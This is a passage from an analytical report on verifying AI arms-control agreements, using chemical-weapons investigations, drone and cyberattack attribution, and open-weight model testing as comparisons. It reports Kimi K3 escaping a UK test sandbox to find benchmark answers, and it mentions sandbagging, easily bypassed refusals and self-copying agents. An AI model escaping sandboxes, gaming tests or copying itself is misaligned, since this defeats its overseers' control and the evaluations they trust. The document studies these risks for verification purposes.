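The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all use of chemical weapons, and its members check compliance through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, part of an annex to the treaty, sets out the procedure for alleged attacks. A member state asks the OPCW's director-general for an investigation and describes the alleged attack as fully as it can. If a team has not left within 24 hours of the request, the director-general must explain why.

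The inspectors have a right to enter any area the attack could have affected, as well as hospitals and refugee camps. They may collect soil, munitions, blood and urine, interview victims, witnesses and doctors, and attend autopsies. Their final report is due within 30 days of their return. It must include anything they learn, such as an impurity in a sample, that might help identify where the weapon came from, but they don't have to name the attacker.

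If the case involves a state outside the treaty, the OPCW works with the UN Secretary-General, who can send investigators under a separate procedure dating from the 1980s. A team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström investigated in Syria under this procedure in 2013, before Syria joined the treaty. The team confirmed that someone had used sarin, a nerve agent, but had no mandate to say who had used it.

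| Body | Could it establish use? | Could it name the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors under the convention | Yes | No explicit power, but they must report clues to a weapon's origin |
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | Yes | Not in its 2013 investigation in Syria |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | Yes | No |
| OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015 to 2017 | It started from the Fact-Finding Mission's findings | Yes |
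| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team, from 2018 | It starts from the Fact-Finding Mission's findings | Yes, but only for attacks in Syria |

### Khan Shaykhun

On April 4, 2017, news spread of a chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in northwestern Syria. Investigators later identified about 100 dead and at least 200 other casualties. According to the OPCW (2017), the first members of its Fact-Finding Mission left within 24 hours for a neighboring country that was treating some of the victims. The mission never visited Khan Shaykhun because the town was in a war zone outside the government's control.

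The day after the attack, mission members watched three autopsies. They visited hospitals and watched staff take blood from ten patients, seven of whom tested positive for exposure. These samples had a complete chain of custody, meaning a record of who held them from collection to analysis. Other people had collected the soil, dead birds and clothing from the town, and the mission received its environmental samples between a week and two months after the attack. It could not fully verify where they had been in the meantime, so it gave them less weight.

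The OPCW's laboratory split most of the samples and sent them to two designated outside laboratories. The Syrian government also supplied samples. The Century Foundation reports that samples from both sides tested identically and matched the OPCW's own, which eased doubts about the chain of custody. The two sides wanted opposite conclusions about who was to blame, so they were unlikely to have faked the same result. After interviewing 34 witnesses, the mission concluded in June that someone had used sarin as a weapon, and all sides accepted this.

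The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism then investigated who was responsible. Its *Seventh report* (2017) lists the eight scenarios investigators began with. The two main ones were that an aircraft had dropped a sarin bomb, and that someone had set off a device on the ground to incriminate the government.

Syria let the investigators visit the airbase from which France and the United States said the plane had flown, and gave them copies of handwritten flight logs. No entry mentioned an attack on Khan Shaykhun, but two recorded flights at the time of the attack, with targets about 8 and 18 kilometers away. Syria said one of the pilots was missing in action. The other said he had come no closer to the town than 7 to 9 kilometers and had carried only conventional bombs. A weapons expert concluded that a plane could hit the town from that distance, depending on its height, speed and path.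 The logs therefore placed Syrian aircraft nearby but didn't show what they had attacked.

The government's own accounts also conflicted. In April it said that its air force bombed the town with conventional weapons around noon. An air force representative later told the investigators that no Syrian aircraft had attacked the town that day.

Somebody had filled the crater with concrete, so forensic experts worked from photographs and videos. They judged that a heavy object moving at high speed had made the crater, most likely a bomb with a small explosive charge. The device Syria described, with up to 10 kilograms of explosive beside a 25-liter container of sarin, would have done more damage to its surroundings. Photographs also showed a filler cap of a type that matched Syrian chemical bombs. But unidentified people had removed the fragments from the crater, and investigators gave the fragments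 less weight because there was no chain of custody.

The chemical evidence was harder to dispute. The OPCW had kept samples of a sarin ingredient when it was removing Syria's declared stockpile in 2014. A laboratory compared five of them with material from Khan Shaykhun and found matching impurities, one of which distillation cannot remove. The sarin had therefore very likely come from Syria's stockpile, though this did not show who had released it. The crater helped to answer that question because it suggested an aerial bomb, and the rebels had no aircraft.

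Some evidence didn't fit. Hospital records showed that 57 patients had arrived before the attack. One person's blood tested negative while their urine tested positive. Medical experts called this combination impossible, and it probably came from contamination. The investigators did not find out whether the hospital records reflected staging or poor record-keeping in the chaos, but decided that the irregularities didn't undermine their main findings. In October 2017 they said they were confident that Syria was responsible. They had no direct proof that a particular plane had dropped the bomb, and relied instead on how well the separate pieces of evidence fit together.

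### How the investigators lost their mandate

The UN Security Council had to renew the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate, and Russia, Syria's ally, could veto renewal. It did so on October 24, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out, although 11 of the council's 15 members voted for renewal. Sanders-Zakre reports in *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* that Russia rejected the Mechanism's findings as illegitimate and demanded substantial reforms. On November 16, Russia vetoed an American proposal for renewal, and the next day it vetoed a Japanese proposal for a 30-day extension. A rival draft backed by Russia received only four votes.

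Governments that wanted investigations to continue turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its members told it to identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) explains that a similar power covering every member was "out of the question" at the time. For any other country, members would have to decide case by case.

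The resulting Investigation and Identification Team names a culprit when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe it is right. This standard is common among international fact-finding bodies and lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that criminal courts often require. The Team cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that a state has broken the convention. By January 2026 it had issued five reports covering seven attacks. The Syrian Network for Human Rights lists six that the Team attributed to the former government's forces, including one in Douma in 2018 that killed 43 named people. The Team attributed the seventh, a mustard gas attack in Marea in 2015, to the Islamic State group.

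The latest report, from the OPCW (2026), came more than nine years after the attack it covers. In October 2016 a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 named people. The Fact-Finding Mission confirmed the use of chlorine in January 2022, and the Team began its own investigation in March 2024. It reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and had experts simulate over 40,000 paths the cylinder might have taken. It also considered whether someone had placed an old cylinder at the scene and paid or persuaded people to pretend to be victims. Syria refused to cooperate with the Team until its government fell in December 2024. The new government then gave the Team documents and full access to the country.

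Before its fall, the accused Syrian government rejected the Team's work. It called a finding about an attack in Saraqib "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. The findings still had some political effect. In April 2021, nine days after the Saraqib report, OPCW members voted to suspend some of Syria's rights under the convention, partly because of gaps in its declaration.

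Elsewhere the OPCW can do much less. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that samples from battlefields in Ukraine contained CS, a riot control agent that the convention bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW has no mandate to say which side used it. It has also received allegations from Sudan, but it can't investigate them on its own initiative.

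### What would replace the samples?

Useful evidence of a banned use of AI survives until investigators arrive, is hard to forge, points to a particular actor, and is outside the accused state's control. None of the main kinds of evidence does well on all four criteria.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | How easy it is to fake | What it can identify | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of commands and decisions | Until someone deletes or overwrites them | Easy, unless an outsider already holds a fingerprint of them | The person who gave or approved an order | Usually the accused |
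| Model weights | As long as someone keeps a copy | Easy to submit a different version | The model's developer, but not necessarily its user | The accused, unless they survive in wreckage |
| Chips from wreckage | Years, if they survive the blast | Hard to manufacture, but easy to plant | A buyer, if sales records match the serial number | Whoever holds the ground |
| Network and radio records | Often only days or weeks | Skilled attackers can leave false traces | A server, transmitter or location | The victim, network companies and the accused |
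| Operators' testimony | Years, though memories fade | Easy for one person, harder for several questioned separately | The people who gave the orders | The accused, until someone defects |

The impurities in the sarin were useful because they came from the way Syria had made it, whether or not anyone wanted to leave a trace. A log entry, by contrast, contains whatever the software's owner programmed it to record. A model's weights are the closest equivalent, because two models trained separately will not end up with the same billions of numbers. If investigators recovered weights from a crashed drone, they could compare them with a reference copy, just as the laboratory compared the sarin with Syria's stockpile.

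Investigators would need a reference for identifying the accused state's models beforehand. A treaty could require each state to deposit fingerprints of the models in its weapons, but these would match only identical versions. To recognize an updated version, investigators would have to compare the weights themselves, which the accused state would probably refuse to hand over.

Digital evidence is easier to share than soil or blood. Some samples from Khan Shaykhun were hard to split, so only one outside laboratory could test them, but investigators can give an identical copy of a file to every laboratory that wants one. If they compute a digital fingerprint of a memory card's contents as soon as they get it, anyone can later check that the contents haven't changed. However, the fingerprint can't show what happened to the card before they got it. Two independent records would help, as the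 two sides' samples did in 2017. If the accused state's log and the victim's recording of a drone's radio signals match to the second, forgery by either side is less likely.

Evidence can also disappear while it is held by a government that says it wants to help. In August 2025 the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a Syrian military base that might count as chemical weapons. It asked the new Syrian authorities to keep them where they were, but security problems delayed its visit. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. The authorities said that someone had removed them in December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors could still examine what might have been fragments at the scrapyard, but if someone deletes a log of AI use, there may be nothing left to examine.

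AI also weakens some older kinds of evidence. In Khan Shaykhun, two videos helped establish that explosions had occurred between 6:42 and 6:52 that morning. Forensic institutes could check that nobody had manipulated the footage. Such checks are harder now that AI can generate convincing video, so investigators will depend more on the original camera or several recordings from different angles.

### A drone strike that nobody approved

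Suppose two neighboring states have banned attacks in which software selects a human target and no person approves the choice. An exploding drone then crosses the border and kills an officer, whose government accuses its neighbor of breaking the ban. To prove this, the government must show that the neighbor's drone carried out the strike, that software chose the target, and that no person approved the choice. If it wants to hold individuals responsible, it must also show who sent the drone to attack in that way.

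The strike is the easiest to prove. Investigators could use the wreckage, radar tracks, witnesses and the damage to the car, much as they did in Syria. A serial number might show that the neighbor bought the drone. The neighbor could reply that it had lost the drone months earlier and that someone had used it to stage the attack. Radar showing that the drone took off from one of the neighbor's bases would be good evidence against that.

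Next, suppose the victim's army was recording radio signals, and the recordings show that jamming cut the drone's link to its operator 90 seconds before impact. The car turned twice during that time and the drone followed it, so software must have been steering. But the operator might have selected the car before losing contact, leaving the software only the task of following it. In that case, a person would have chosen the target, and the strike would not violate the ban.

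The drone's memory could settle this if it showed when the software first marked the car and whether an approval had arrived by then, but the explosion would probably destroy the memory. If the model survived, investigators could run it on similar video to see whether it selects cars without help. If it did, that would show the drone could have chosen the officer itself, but not that it had.

The neighbor holds the rest of the evidence. Its mission file might show that a commander had sent the drone to attack any military vehicle in a certain area. It might instead show that the operator had required approval for each target and the software had ignored this, or that the operator had approved the car in time. An innocent state would want to show its log to prove that the operator had given approval, but a guilty one could forge a log that showed the same thing.

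Suppose investigators are 95 percent sure that the neighbor's drone carried out the strike. If so, they think it 70 percent likely that software chose the car. If that is also true, they are 50 percent sure that a particular commander authorized an attack without human approval. Their confidence in the whole accusation is

0.95 × 0.70 × 0.50 ≈ 0.33

Investigators could publish a strong finding about the strike and still think the accusation against the commander is probably wrong. The OPCW separates use from attribution, which makes sense here too, because a dispute about the commander need not cast doubt on the finding about the drone.

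A treaty could also make the last step less important. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state answers for what its armed forces do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their orders. The two neighbors could agree that each is responsible for any attack by its military's software, whoever authorized it. Investigators would then need to identify the commander only for a criminal trial. They would still have to show that software chose the target without approval, which is the hardest thing to prove from wreckage.

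### How cyberattacks are attributed

Investigators of cyberattacks also treat what happened and who did it as separate questions. After linking the attacker's software and servers to a known group, they look for evidence that a government directs the group. This step often depends on secret intelligence. For example, the destructive software NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world in June 2017. Britain, the United States and other governments did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018, and Russia denied responsibility.

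Technical traces can mislead investigators about who carried out an attack. Hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained apparent links to North Korea. Researchers found that some of these links were forged, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Evidence about people is sometimes better. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian officers in The Hague with equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). One of them had kept a receipt for a taxi ride from a street beside a military intelligence building to a Moscow airport.

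When an AI agent is involved, investigators must also determine whether it did what its operators wanted. They may be able to tell only from the operator's records, as in the Hugging Face break-in. For a ban on using AI in cyberattacks, they would also have to show that AI carried out the attack. Speed and volume are clues, but human hackers can achieve both with ordinary automated tools.

No international body has the job of checking such accusations. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should substantiate them, but left each state to decide how. Governments therefore tend to publish joint accusations with their allies. These can persuade countries that already trust the accusers, but neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to accept the other's findings against it.

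### Flight recorders for AI weapons

Some of these problems would be easier to solve if weapons had to keep records that their owners couldn't alter. The EU's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must generally keep the logs for at least six months, but the act doesn't cover military systems. Under Gubrud and Altmann's 2013 proposal, weapons would also have to keep logs, and investigators would examine the full logs later.

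Many small drones could not carry a flight recorder like an airliner's, because the casing that protects it in a crash weighs several kilograms. Storage is less of a problem, since 20 minutes of video at 5 megabits a second takes up 750 megabytes. A drone that explodes on impact would have to transmit its records beforehand, and jamming might prevent that. The most reliable place to keep the approval record is therefore the operator's control station, but the accused state controls that station.

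A state can also hide a recorder. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Soviet Union secretly recovered the airliner's flight recorders and denied having them. Russia handed over the tapes only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

A neutral registry could make it harder to forge an approval after an attack. Each approval would include the target, the time and the officer's digital signature, and the control station would send the registry a fingerprint of it before the attack. In the drone case, suppose the strike happened at 2:07 p.m. If the registry received the fingerprint at 2:05, the neighbor can't have written the approval after the strike. If nothing had arrived by 2:07, the neighbor would have to explain why. The treaty could treat a missing approval as a violation in itself, so the accuser would no longer have to prove that nobody approved the strike.

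The neighbor could get around this by sending fingerprints of 200 approvals, one for each car on the road, and later revealing only the one that matched. To prevent this, the registry would have to limit each drone to one approval for each target it attacks, and investigators would need the right to open all the others. A state could also have software sign the approvals with an officer's key, or have an officer approve everything the software suggests. In both cases the registry would show that an approval existed, but it couldn't show whether a person had thought about it.

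Militaries would also object that the timing of fingerprints could warn an enemy of an attack, although sending them on a fixed schedule, with dummy messages in between, would help conceal the attack. The contents of an opened record could reveal how the military finds its targets. A drone that has lost contact may come across a target nobody has approved, and a commander who expects heavy jamming will not want to send it home. A state that plans to break the ban can also use drones it never registered.

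### Who would investigate?

Cybersecurity offers two models for an investigating body. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an independent organization, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could publish evidence linking cyberattacks to particular states. The same year, researchers at RAND proposed a consortium of technical and legal experts without government members, so that no state could block its findings. But governments hold much of the best evidence, and intelligence agencies would be reluctant to share it with outsiders.

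The Syrian investigators could not compel anyone to give evidence, so they depended on witnesses, friendly governments and, in the end, a change of regime. An AI body would have the same difficulty, and would also need the help of companies. An AI company might be willing to provide its records of a customer's requests, but if it were based in the accuser's country, a rival state would suspect it of choosing which records to provide. Investigators could partly address this by collecting the full set of records themselves and having laboratories from several countries analyze copies.

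The body would also need permission to name culprits before the first serious accusation, because afterwards the accused state and its allies would have a reason to refuse it. A mandate from the UN Security Council would be fragile, since both the United States and China have vetoes. The OPCW's members got around Russia's Security Council veto by voting in the OPCW itself, which was possible only because a treaty and a trained inspectorate already existed. Even then, they let investigators name culprits only for attacks in one country.

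## What changes when a model's weights are public?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can download the model and test it, including a rival government that the developer would never have let into its offices. The rival needs no treaty or permission, and the developer doesn't find out what the rival tested. This makes the testers' job easier than that of people investigating a drone strike or a classified network, who depend largely on what the accused state hands over. But a government that develops AI in secret can keep outsiders from testing its models or even knowing that they exist.

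Publishing a model's weights helps most with verifying a capability prohibition. It helps less with a behavior prohibition, because anyone can modify a copy and run it with different tools. It makes a use prohibition harder to verify, because no company sees what people ask the copies to do.

### Testing without permission

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without using their developers' services. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It also had them attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that the open models performed like leading closed models released four to seven months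 earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

One attack on the simulated network cost only about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, the testers asked again.

Testers who have the weights can also fine-tune the model and study its internal activity for as long as they like, which developers rarely allow with a closed model. If they suspect sandbagging, they can train the model on worked examples without anyone's permission. They also know they are testing the published model. Still, AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

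Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained versions of the model to solve hacking puzzles and, separately, to help create biological threats, then tested them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that these versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and that this contributed to the company's decision to release gpt-oss. A rival government could run the same experiment on any open model.

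### The British and American test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. Without waiting for the weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the version Moonshot already offered online and published a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on July 23. They ran only a selection of their tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted.

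One was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards turning each one into a working attack. The average score for the leading American models comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

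| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but its one complete attack in ten attempts still matters. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who runs it 30 times has a 96 percent chance of at least one success. Ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, which could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent, and the simulated network had no defenders.

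The American companies' closed models ran without their safeguards, which outsiders can't switch off by themselves. Kimi K3 ran with its safeguards on, but they didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A Chinese laboratory could now repeat the Kimi K3 tests, since both the model and ExploitBench are public, but not the American ones, because the published results don't name the leading US models and the public versions have their safeguards on.

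That October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, objected to the idea that only the leaders in AI are qualified to judge its risks. Its commentary, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, argues that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so many more research institutes and governments can test open models and reproduce safety problems. This argument challenges Washington's authority to judge those risks but doesn't dispute CAISI's figures, and it would apply equally to Chinese tests of American open models.

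Beijing would also find the test results harder to accept because they came from the US government, which was accusing the model's developer of theft. Around the time of the test, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this might explain the weak hacking scores, since Anthropic blocks advanced requests for attacks and the copied outputs would contain few examples of attacks.

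### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, and the weights became public on November 4. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on later training.

Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at hacking as this training continued. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had not set out to teach the model to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the many tasks it rewarded the model for solving. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept ordinary programming tasks.

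It then compared a version trained with the security material to the version for release, using an internal test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to get the program to run whatever code the model supplied, despite the usual defenses. Within three attempts, the version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the version for release solved 81 percent.

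Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model still solved 81 percent of the tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 scored 33.3 percent on the same test, so the later training raised the score by nearly 48 points even without that material. Practice at ordinary programming seems to teach a good deal of hacking, so a developer could not be sure of complying with a ban on hacking ability just by leaving out data that is obviously about hacking.

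When Moonshot announced its new Kimi model, it said it did not want the open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash was already ahead, with a score of 85.7 percent, as were closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under this principle, the permitted level of capability rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. Thinking Machines, another developer of open models, writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability is important but not sufficient.

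| Moonshot's claim | Could an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|
| The released model solves 81 percent of the tasks | Roughly, by testing the weights on similar flaws |
| A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent | Not without access to that version |
| Moonshot removed the security material | Not from the weights, which contain no list of training data |
| Leading closed models are better at hacking | In part, by paying for access to them, though their filters may block the test |

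Two independent tests of the model measured other things, so neither confirms the 9.5-point reduction. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the model's general performance before the weights were public (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). After the release, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model almost always refused direct requests for help with an attack but that its refusals were easy to bypass.

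Further training could probably restore at least some of what Moonshot removed. Anyone with the weights can easily undo a refusal, because the model still has the ability. Restoring missing practice is harder because it requires security material and enough chips to train a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. A government could afford this, but most criminals probably couldn't. The 90.5 percent version shows that the same underlying model can reach that score, but this may not be its maximum, because Moonshot wasn't trying to build the best possible hacker.

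### Abilities that appear after release

The developer of a closed model can respond to a dangerous discovery by adding safeguards, banning users or withdrawing the model. AISI warns that publishing a model's weights permanently removes these options, because anyone may have kept a copy.

Kimi K3 shows why this matters for inspectors. In July, British and American testers found that it couldn't turn any of the 41 browser flaws into a full attack. Its weights were public by early August. By October, Moonshot had trained the same underlying model further, raising its score on the company's own hacking test from 33.3 to more than 80 percent. Anyone who had downloaded Kimi K3 over the summer already had a model that could be trained to that level, though they would have needed chips and expertise like Moonshot's to do it.

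If a treaty had banned models above 50 percent on Moonshot's test, inspectors could have correctly cleared Kimi K3 in July and then had no way to recall it in October. A limit for open models would therefore need a wider safety margin than a limit for closed ones, and testers would have to estimate how much several months of further training could raise a model's score. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access that depend on demonstrated safety, and Thinking Machines also favors widening access in stages. Developers can reverse the early stages if they find a problem, but not the final one.

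### Behavior depends on who runs the copy

Outsiders can also test how an open model tends to behave. In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 exploited a configuration flaw to get out of a UK test environment and onto the internet, where it searched for a benchmark's answers. *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, credits a group called Frontier Security with revealing this. By contrast, most of what outsiders know about the American models' break-ins that year came from the developers.

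The result of such a test depends on the setup. Agarwal (2026) audited Kimi K3 in two configurations. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with written reasoning on and a filter in place. In the other, a third party hosted the published weights without either. The results differed so much that Agarwal considers a single score too unstable to base policy on. An inspector could find a forbidden tendency in one configuration while Moonshot truthfully reported that it was absent in the other.

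After release, there is also no central set of logs. Each operator keeps its own records, if any, and may have modified the model. If a modified copy breaks into a network by itself, a treaty has to specify whether to blame the original developer, whoever modified the model or whoever was running it. The operator seems the best choice, because only the operator can stop the copy and hand over its logs, but a victim may have trouble identifying the operator.

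Public weights also make a ban on self-copying harder to check, because an agent built on a public model can copy itself without sending its weights out of a data center. It can rent a server and download the weights from a public website.

### Uses that no company sees

If a government runs a downloaded model on its own computers, developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek can't see its requests, so they can't report suspicious ones as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Kimi K3's license wouldn't help either. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the license's commercial conditions apply to large services for outside customers, not to internal use.

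Physical evidence also becomes less informative. If investigators recovered a widely downloaded model from a crashed drone, they could learn almost nothing from it about who sent the drone.

Large models still need hardware after their weights are public. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that an attacker needs good tools and computing power as well as weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an operator needs at least 18 of them to hold one copy. A criminal might have to rent these from a company that keeps billing records. A state could run several copies on 100 chips, which fit in a shipping container that satellites would be unlikely to find.

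### Is a country's best open model its best model?

A published model sets a minimum for what a country can build but gives little evidence of the maximum, because developers and governments choose what to publish.

OpenAI's open and closed models differ widely on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. According to figures from the US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, the open gpt-oss scored 42.2 percent and the closed GPT-5 scored 65.6 percent. A foreign analyst who judged OpenAI by its open model would have badly underestimated the company. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 percent, so the analyst might even have concluded that Moonshot was ahead on this test.

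Moonshot had a better hacking model than the one it published, since the 90.5 percent version came from its own training. Alibaba has published the weights of one large model, Qwen3.8-Max, but it kept the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, private when it launched the model in mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba said the new model's performance rivaled that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Foreign governments can test whatever version Alibaba sells online, but they can't study the weights or retrain them.

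Beijing may also want companies to hold back more. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the government ran a secret program, the open models would reveal even less about China's best models.

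### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's most sensitive data and of agents for defense, critical infrastructure and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws.

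Other models would need a license if they used at least 10²⁶ training operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable (Rong, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). A foreign analyst can count a published model's parameters and test its abilities, but can't determine the number of training operations from the weights. For a closed model, the analyst can do little more than estimate its ranking.

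The draft exempts technology that is already public, and Yuyuan Tantian describes the license for new open-source releases as nearly automatic. Rong gives the examples of Kimi K3, which is over the parameter limit, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is among the top ten, both exempt because their weights are public. ERNIE 5.0 is also over the parameter limit but isn't exempt, because it is closed. It is unclear how this exemption fits with the ban on exporting malware technology, since a general model that writes good malware would seem to escape the controls once its weights were public.

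Using a Chinese model through a website or app doesn't count as an export either. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the interim registration for open release and overseas licensing. Public comment on the draft closed on November 15.

These rules control only the transfer of technology abroad, so a company can build a model above every threshold and keep it at home. A capability prohibition would forbid this. The draft also favors publication, whereas a capability prohibition would probably place the heaviest burden on developers that publish.

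### Would a capability ban punish openness?

If a treaty had banned models that solve more than 75 percent of Moonshot's hacking tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have violated it, and any government could have shown this within days of the weights' release. A military laboratory with a model that solved 95 percent could have kept it on a sealed network, where a rival might never have learned of it. The ban would have stopped Moonshot from releasing its model but might not have stopped the laboratory from using a more capable one.

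A company whose model was close to the limit would be safer keeping the weights private, so the ban would discourage public release, which makes verification easiest. Inspectors might then see fewer violations partly because developers had hidden them.

Some extra burden on open developers is still reasonable, because publishing a dangerous model gives it to everyone permanently. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing models able to significantly help amateurs do serious harm would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. The essay also argues that open weights reduce the larger risk of AI takeover by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. A ban that pushed developers towards secrecy would lose those benefits as well as the evidence.

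Defenders of a capability ban can reply that foreign testers can still examine closed models to some extent if companies sell access to them. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and Chinese laboratories can pay to use many American models, though the company can block accounts, filter questions, see what the testers ask, or give them a weaker version. Foreign testers can establish that such a model has at least a certain ability, but they can't retrain it to look for more. They don't have even this limited access to a secret government model.

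Governments could instead ban publishing the weights of models above a certain level of ability. A rival could verify this much more easily than a ban on building such models, because a developer can't publish weights in secret. But the ban wouldn't restrict the strongest closed models, including those of intelligence agencies and armed forces. It would also limit the most capable AI to the few who can build it, an approach that Yuyuan Tantian criticizes as American.

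## Which violations can be caught before harm?

A state can be certain that a rival has published a dangerous model's weights and still be too late to prevent the harm. Arms controllers speak of timely detection when a state discovers a violation early enough to act before it does its harm. Counting from the moment the violation begins, the test is

time to detect + time to respond < time to harm

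The response includes everything between the alarm and the remedy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 US assessment of verifying limits on strategic nuclear arms. That assessment treated judging the importance of a violation and having countermeasures ready as separate tasks from collecting the evidence. In an AI case, a government would have to agree internally on what an alarm meant, confront the other side and choose a remedy before it could carry one out.

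### Where evidence first appears

| Stage | Capability prohibition | Behavior prohibition | Use prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips acquired | Indirect evidence of what a state could train | None | Occasionally a suspicious purchase |
| Training | Size of the run, training data, tests of unfinished versions | Early signs of a tendency | None |
| Testing | First direct evidence of the finished model's ability | First direct evidence of a tendency | None |
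| Internal use | Unexpectedly good results | First logs of ordinary operation | First logs of requests |
| Release | Outsiders can test the model | Users report odd behavior | The company sees suspicious requests, unless the weights are public |
| Harmful act | Confirmation that the model has the ability | The event itself | The event itself |
| Investigation | Which model it was | Whether anyone ordered the act | Who ordered the act |

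A capability prohibition produces evidence earliest. Chips show only what a state could train, but a large training run takes months and, as Daley points out, can generate evidence before the model is complete. The violation also comes well before the harm, because somebody still has to use the model. Under prohibitions on behaviors and uses, the violation and the harm often happen together. But a model can do harm before its release, as the American models' break-ins during testing in 2026 showed.

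### How nuclear inspectors set their schedule

The IAEA bases the timing of its inspections on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods and made every other part of the weapon.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
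|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
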